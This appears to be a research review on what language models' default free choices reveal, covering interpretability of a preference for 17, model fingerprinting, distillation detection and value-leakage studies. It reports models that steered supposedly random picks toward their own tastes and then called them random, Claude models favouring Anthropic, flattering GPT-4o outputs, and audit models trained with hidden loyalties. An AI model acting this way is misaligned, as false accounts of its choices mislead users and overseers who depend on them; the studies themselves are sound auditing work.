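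The edit still affects step 4 because the model stores intermediate results for every position in the text and uses them when it writes later tokens. The edit changed some of the results stored just before the answer. When the researchers restored the original results in two of the later layers, the answer went back to 17. Those two layers accounted for about 68% of the edit's effect on the choice between 7 and 5.

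From there, the effect spreads over several parts of the model. One attention head, a component that reads the stored results, had the largest measured effect and accounted for about 36% of the change. Replacing the output of the other 31 heads in its layer was also enough to bring back 17. The researchers traced part of the route but do not claim to have found all of it.

The answer changed so easily because 17 and 15 were nearly tied. The edit lowered the probability of 17 from 59.6% to 49.2% and raised that of 15 from 40.4% to 50.7%. With another wording and a slightly larger edit, a final 7 went from about 56,000 to about 39,000 times as likely as a final 5, so the answer was still 17. That relative change was almost as large as the one that changed the answer.

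A change in the default answer between two versions of a model is therefore poor evidence of how much training changed the preference. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's default switched from 25 to 14, but its answers were spread almost evenly before the switch.

### Why control doesn't show origin

One neuron can raise 17 from 2% to 77%. Huang and Liu tested whether the preference comes from that neuron by giving it values that it takes in ordinary use. Asking the model to pick a number with equal probabilities produces different answers, and a different value of the neuron, than a plain request does. The researchers copied the neuron's value from one kind of request to the other.

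The answers hardly changed on average. On a scale where 1 means a complete change to the other request's answers, the three models scored between 0.001 and 0.017. Some individual swaps had larger effects, but often in opposite directions. In a similar test on Qwen3-4B, copying the model's whole internal state at that layer scored 0.42, while copying the neuron alone scored −0.06. Most of what normally distinguishes the two requests must therefore lie outside that neuron.

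Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, found the same gap in a different behaviour, declining to answer questions. A feature of Gemma 2 2B is active when a question is about a person or film the model doesn't recognise. When they pushed the model strongly in the direction of that feature, it declined to answer 79% of questions about unfamiliar subjects, up from 33%. When they set the feature to a high value within its normal range, the rate changed by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance.

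Their test can detect real effects, since setting a direction linked to refusing instructions to a value from its normal range raised refusals by 29 points. So the weak results for the other feature, and probably for the number neuron, aren't just a failure of the method. A large edit can make the model do things that its ordinary activity wouldn't.

Even if one neuron carried the whole preference in ordinary use, finding it would only show where the finished model computes the preference, not whether web text, fine-tuning examples or a reward gave the neuron that role. Huang and Liu state that how training produced the preference for 17 remains an open question.

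Their method could help find the origin of a preference if researchers applied it to models from different stages of training. Ansari found that when picking a number from 1 to 30, the Qwen3-4B base model favoured 15 and the tuned model favoured 17. Copying small groups of weights from the tuned model into the base model would show which post-training changes were enough to replace 15 with 17. Linking those changes to particular training examples would take another experiment.

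### When free choices show a planted cause

The planted preferences were easiest to see when someone asked about the right subject and compared the answers with an unaltered model's. A student that answers "owl" 60% of the time stands out because the original model did so only 12% of the time. The 60% wouldn't look suspicious by itself, since Gemini used the name Aris Thorne in 93% of its answers about an expert, and nobody is known to have planted that name.

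An auditor who doesn't know the subject of the preference could ask both models a hundred questions with one-word answers, 20 times each. A rise from 12% to 60% would be hard to miss, because about 12 of the 20 answers would be "owl" instead of two or three. This takes only 2,000 calls to each model, and it would also work for a favourite country or name. It would probably miss a preference that appears only in long answers, or one that the model has learned to hide.

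The favourite a model names may also differ from what it chooses. The owl student might say that it likes owls and still put a fox in every story. *Subliminal Learning* mainly measured which favourite the student named. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) uses a design that could distinguish stated preferences from choices. It gives each character five random preference weights between −100 and 100, then collects decisions and self-reports in separate conversations, so a self-report can't simply repeat an earlier decision.

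An auditor can also find a preference without finding its cause. Searching for "Elena Rodriguez" finds the training documents for four of the five subjects. Searching for "owl" would not find the lists that produced that preference, because they contain only numbers, and the auditor might wrongly rule them out.

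## Whether defaults are useful for checking alignment

An auditor who has found a default but not its cause might still be able to use it. A default could help identify a model, show that one model learned from another, reveal an unintended reward, or show what a model values. Only the last two are directly about alignment, and they are harder to establish than a model's identity.

### Identifying a model

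Many customers buy access to a model through a reseller, which could secretly substitute a cheaper one. To test for this, *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) asked 165 models ten questions with one-word answers in four languages, usually 30 times each. The survey, which cost $34, asked for random numbers, letters, words, colours, animals and cities, a coin flip, and a favourite number and colour.

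Bruckner scored the difference between two sets of answers from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no answers in common). Two halves of one model's answers typically differed by 0.14, and answers from two different models by 0.46. At the cut-off where the two error rates were equal, the test rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted the same share of impostors.

The error rate would probably be higher in practice, because a dishonest reseller would be likely to substitute a smaller version of the same model, which is harder to detect than a rival picked at random. Genuine models also vary between providers, typically by 0.23. In 10 of 34 comparisons, two providers' versions of the same model differed by more than the closest 5% of pairs of different models do. One of these 10 was GPT-4 from Microsoft's Azure and from OpenAI, which differed by 0.39, less than the 0.46 typical of two different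 models. Bruckner's statement that these versions differ more than two different models typically do is therefore wrong for at least one of them.

Other researchers identify models from longer answers. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) uses a single reply containing 294 integers. *FLIPS* (2026) uses sequences of two symbols, and proposes that a regulator could save money by recognising a model that someone has already audited. That would be safe only if models with the same number habits also behave alike in other ways. A little harmful fine-tuning might change a model's behaviour while barely affecting its random numbers.

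These methods all require the auditor to question the model. Someone who has only a finished story must rely on the text. A name such as Elara is weak evidence of which model wrote it, but the full text contains much more. Bruckner cites work by Sun and colleagues, who matched whole chat replies to one of five models with 97% accuracy.

Defaults are therefore good evidence of a model's identity when an auditor can ask many questions and has a trusted copy for comparison. They help with alignment indirectly, by letting the auditor check that the model people use is the one that passed the safety tests.

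### Detecting training on another model's answers

Developers sometimes train a model on a competitor's answers without permission, a form of distillation. Defaults can pass between models this way, as the name Elena Rodriguez did from Claude's documents to the models trained on them. But a shared default is weak evidence of copying if unrelated models have it too. Most models pick 7 when asked for a number from 1 to 10, so a model that does the same could have learned it from almost any source.

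Copied habits can also disappear. Nvidia built one of its Nemotron models from Llama 3.3, but in Bruckner's survey the model's answers were closer to Qwen models' answers than to any Llama's. Bruckner concludes that heavy post-training can overwrite the signs of a model's ancestry.

A convincing test needs to show what independent models would do. In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) trained two sets of comparison models, one on a teacher's written reasoning and one only on reference answers. They then measured how well a suspect model predicted the teacher's reasoning and checked which set it resembled. At a threshold that would wrongly flag 2% of independent models, the test identified every distilled one. The study covered one teacher and one type of suspect. The test also requires the suspect's probabilities, which many companies don't provide.

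Developers can instead plant a watermark, a faint statistical pattern in a model's answers that a secret key determines. *Watermark Basins* (2026) compares a suspect model's answers with the real key and with decoy keys that nobody used. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, this method detected 79% of 1,200 distilled models with one kind of watermark and 45% with another. A natural default has no decoys, so an auditor can't easily estimate how often it would appear by chance.

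A shared default is a reason to investigate but not proof of copying. According to *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026), companies mostly look for copying by monitoring requests, for example by linking suspicious accounts through their IP addresses.

### Noticing an unintended reward

A developer could use defaults as an early warning during training. OpenAI noticed its models' goblin habit only after a release. Sending the same open requests to every saved version might have revealed it sooner.

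Suppose a word's rate triples from 1 to 3 in every 1,000 answers. With 10,000 answers from each version of the model, the developer would expect about 10 uses in the earlier version and 30 in the later one. If the true rate had not changed, 40 uses would split at least that unevenly, in that direction, about once in 900 cases. A developer tracking 10,000 words of similar frequency would therefore see about 11 such rises by chance. It could check those 11 against its reward scores in an afternoon, but an outsider without access to the rewards could not.

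Counting words would not reveal an unintended reward for something like flattery. The RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that used people's thumbs-up ratings and made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem, and the company withdrew the update within days. So although an unexpected default is worth investigating, finding none is only weak evidence that training rewarded what was intended.

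### Picks presented as random

The most ambitious use of free choices is to learn what a model values. The most relevant evidence comes from *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), which defines value leakage as a model's values influencing an answer against the user's wishes. The leakage is covert if a user who believed what the model wrote would think the answer unbiased.

They tested recent Claude, GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Kimi models, though not every model on every task. In each task they changed a detail that shouldn't affect the answer:

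| Task | Detail that changed | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a quantity, such as the number of spots on all giraffes | Whether a high or a low estimate sends money to a good cause | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro landed on the good side about 90% of the time, GPT-5.6 58% |
| Estimate the chance that the AI bubble bursts | The company in which the user might invest | Claude models gave lower chances for Anthropic |
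| Estimate the chance that language models lead to human-level AI | The company tagged in a sceptical tweet | Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were more optimistic when the tweet tagged Anthropic |
| List research relevant to a job offer | The current and prospective employers | Claude models' lists favoured leaving more when Anthropic made the offer |
| Pick the best of four answers | The model named as each answer's author | Claude Code and Codex favoured answers credited to stronger models |
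| Pick one of two leisure activities at random | The activities | Most models leaned towards activities they had rated highly |

The job task shows how an open choice can matter. Many papers would have been suitable, but one about making a dull job more interesting appeared in 50% of Claude Fable 5's answers when the offer came from Anthropic, and in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. A reader who saw only one list of papers could not detect this difference.

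Nobody can tell from a single answer whether a bias affected it, so Betley and colleagues estimate the share of biased answers from the totals. If a favoured outcome occurs at a rate $p_0$ without the biasing detail and $p_1$ with it, the share is

$$p_{\text{biased}}=\frac{p_1-p_0}{1-p_0}$$

For example, a rise from 50% to 90% means that 80% of answers were biased. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then sorted the models' written reasoning by whether it admitted a bias, mentioned a possible one, didn't mention one or denied one. The researchers attributed as many of the biased answers as possible to the most candid group before moving to the next. If 30% of all answers in this example reached the favoured outcome and admitted the bias, at least another 50% must have been biased without admitting it.

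For the leisure task, they asked each model to score 100 weekend activities around Los Angeles from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, a group of friends asked the model to settle a debate between two of the activities "completely at random", without considering any preferences. Each model made 10,000 picks in each of three settings: with no tools, with a clock that gave the time to a millionth of a second, and with a fair coin.

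The table shows the correlation between an activity's score and how often the model picked it. A fair model would score about zero.

| Model | No tools | Clock | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.68 | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.61 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.46 | −0.24 | −0.10 |

These are correlations across activities, so 0.82 doesn't mean that 82% of the picks followed a preference. If a model chose its preferred activity in 70% of pairs, 40% of its picks would count as biased under the formula.

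The clock results are the most revealing, because any fixed rule for reading the time would have given a nearly fair draw. Claude Opus 4.7 had scored climbing Mount Baldy at 73 and bottle service at a nightclub at 20.5. In one case, it read an even number on the clock and then assigned even numbers to Mount Baldy. In another, that rule would have selected the nightclub, so it used a different rule and picked Mount Baldy again. The bias almost disappeared with a coin, where there is an obvious rule that heads means the first option.

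The models rarely admitted steering the choice, and their replies to the user were less candid than their reasoning. Sometimes a model described a deliberate choice in its reasoning, then called it random in its reply. However, the researchers' label "denies bias" is too harsh for this task. It includes answers with no explanation of how the model chose, such as a bare "Mount Baldy", which aren't really denials.

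A model that answers 17 and calls it random also gives a false account of its choice, but picking 17 serves no purpose, and the model may be unable to choose evenly. The leisure picks matter more because the model's own scores predict which options it favours, and in the clock setting it could have chosen fairly. The friends had asked the model to ignore preferences and would have believed that it had. People who supervise AI systems often depend on the systems' accounts of what they did, so a false account that hides a consistent preference is much closer to an alignment problem than a favourite number is.

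### Whether the picks reveal values

The picks could also reflect what a model thinks is good for the user. Betley and colleagues tested this by asking for a second score, for the user's welfare. For Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the preference score still predicted the picks after they adjusted for welfare, but the welfare score predicted almost nothing after they adjusted for preference. Both scores helped predict GPT-5.5's picks, and welfare was the better predictor for Claude Opus 4.8. The two scores were too closely related to settle the question. Either way, the user didn't get the random pick they asked for, but steering friends away from a risky outing is a more benign fault than promoting the model's own tastes.

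The bias also depends on how much the model reasons. In the no-tools setting, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote reasoning before only 1.7% of its picks, so its figure of 0.68 mostly reflects immediate answers. At the highest reasoning setting, neither it nor Claude Opus 4.8 showed a bias. The researchers suggest that these models may intend to be fair but need to reason at length to correct a bias. That explanation fits the immediate answers better than it fits cases where a model read the clock and then invented a rule.

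The results about Anthropic drew more criticism. In the forum discussion of *Value Leakage*, a commenter reanalysed the AI bubble data and found that the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI varied about fivefold across three wordings. Gemini also gave its lowest estimate when the user mentioned Anthropic, although it has no obvious reason to favour that company. The researchers replied that Gemini often openly discussed the company the user mentioned, which explained its shift but not Claude's. They added that the tweet and job tasks are less ambiguous, and agreed that 20 wordings would have measured the effect of wording better. The bubble task alone is poor evidence of loyalty to Anthropic, but the job task makes such loyalty reasonably plausible.

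Even a real preference may have little effect on a model's work, though it can predict the model's advice. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) asked five models to compare 72 potential donation recipients. The models' preferences were consistent and closely matched their advice to users about where to donate, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they liked less.

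The researchers then told the models that correct answers on a reading test would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse and two showed no clear difference. Accuracy differed by less than one percentage point in the model with the clearest effect. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks with software tools, though the samples were too small to rule out a slight one. The models' preferences predicted another matter of opinion very well but were almost no help in predicting the quality of their work.

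### Free choices in published evaluations

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models "free time" to write whatever they liked. They had a language model turn the results into questions that would prompt similar texts, then let the 20 models choose between these and real questions from Quora. The models had to answer the question they chose. Nearly all of them preferred the questions based on their free writing, so what a model writes unprompted may predict its later choices. But the models also preferred well-written questions, so the language model's writing style could explain part of the result.

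Wang and colleagues call many of the preferences emergent, meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. That conclusion is premature. The lighthouse stories had no obvious origin either until researchers searched Olmo's training data. The study is more convincing on a practical point. All 20 models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome, which could harm users whatever the cause.

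Some developers publish similar tests. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, from April 2026, reports which tasks the model chose in a section on the model's welfare, separate from the assessment of alignment. According to the online summary *Task Preferences*, the model most preferred ethical dilemmas, questions about AI introspection and inventing fictional worlds, and least preferred requests for revenge, hacking and propaganda. It was the first of six models to show a statistically significant preference for tasks with more autonomy.

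Another summary, *Model Welfare Assessment*, says that the model's stated preferences seemed more reliable than those of earlier models, partly because leading questions changed them less. The model's dislike of harmful tasks is welcome, but training it to refuse such requests would produce the same dislike. The dislike also doesn't show whether the model would take a harmful step to finish a long task. Developers test this behavior directly. Anthropic (2026) describes simulations used to test AI agents from six companies for serious misconduct.

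### What a reliable test would need

A default is a useful diagnostic only if it persists when the prompt is reworded. Many defaults don't, including Claude's preference for "Marcus". A tester should therefore use many wordings and count each as one observation, since even a thousand answers to one wording are weak evidence of how the model will answer another. Results also depend on which answers the format allows. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares the values that models state with their choices in concrete situations, and finds that the two match better when models can express no preference while stating their values. When models can also decline to choose in the concrete situations, many decline almost every time and the match disappears.

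The test must also detect a cause that is known to be there, which researchers can check by planting preferences in models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for such trials. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, and doesn't disclose it when asked. Auditors found behaviours taught through invented documents more easily than those taught through demonstrations. A success rate measured on models trained one way may therefore be too high for models trained another way.

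False alarms are probably the hardest problem, because harmless habits are so common. Suppose a company checks 1,000 model versions for new defaults, and 10 of them have a serious fault in their training. The check raises an alarm for 90% of the faulty versions, and for the 20% of sound versions that have picked up a new but harmless habit. All these figures are invented:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
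|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Sound | 198 | 792 | 990 |

Only 9 of the 207 alarms are real:

$$P(\text{fault}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{9}{9+198}\approx 4.3\%$$

More than 95% of the alarms are false, even though the check catches nearly every fault. To make half the alarms real, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 20% to about 0.9%. It could also run a second test on the 207 flagged versions. If that test caught 90% of the faulty versions among them and wrongly flagged 5% of the sound ones, about 8 real alarms and 10 false ones would remain, but only if the same harmless habits didn't trigger both tests.

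If the check raises no alarm, the chance that a version has a fault falls from 1% to about 0.13%. That would be valuable, but it assumes the check catches 90% of faults, and nobody has measured that rate for checks based on favourite numbers or names.

Finally, a developer shouldn't be able to pass the test by hiding the symptom, for example by banning goblins or common character names in the prompt. Similarly, the coin in the leisure task made the picks nearly fair without changing the models' scores for the activities. Fixed questions can also leak into training data, which is one reason Anthropic gives for building Bloom, a tool that writes new tests for a chosen behaviour.

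### The case for using them anyway

Free choices are cheap to collect. Bruckner's survey cost 21 cents per model, and anyone with ordinary access could repeat it. A model asked whether it would deceive a user can also give the approved answer regardless of what it would actually do, but there is no approved answer to give when it is asked to name a country or choose a paper. This advantage is smaller when the model is asked to pick at random, because a model that recognises the test can choose by coin flip.

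The most serious objection is that many causes produce the same default, and more sampling won't show which one is responsible. This is decisive for an outsider who has one model and no training data, but weaker for a developer, who needs the default only to know where to look and can then compare saved versions of the model, look up the rewards and retrain.

Critics could also say that harmless habits show nothing about how a model behaves when the stakes are high. The evidence so far supports them. Slama and colleagues found hardly any effect on work, and Betley and colleagues looked for value leakage in tests of dangerous capabilities, where a model might deliberately underperform, and didn't find it in current models. A false report about a random pick is a partial exception, because developers want honesty and the test measures it directly. But a false report about a weekend outing is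 still very different from one about sabotage.

The last objection is that developers can remove a default without fixing what caused it in training. Outsiders can make this harder by keeping their questions private and changing them often. A developer that uses defaults to find mistakes in its own training has little reason to hide those mistakes, but it might still do so by accident if it filters out an embarrassing word before anyone has checked which reward favoured it.
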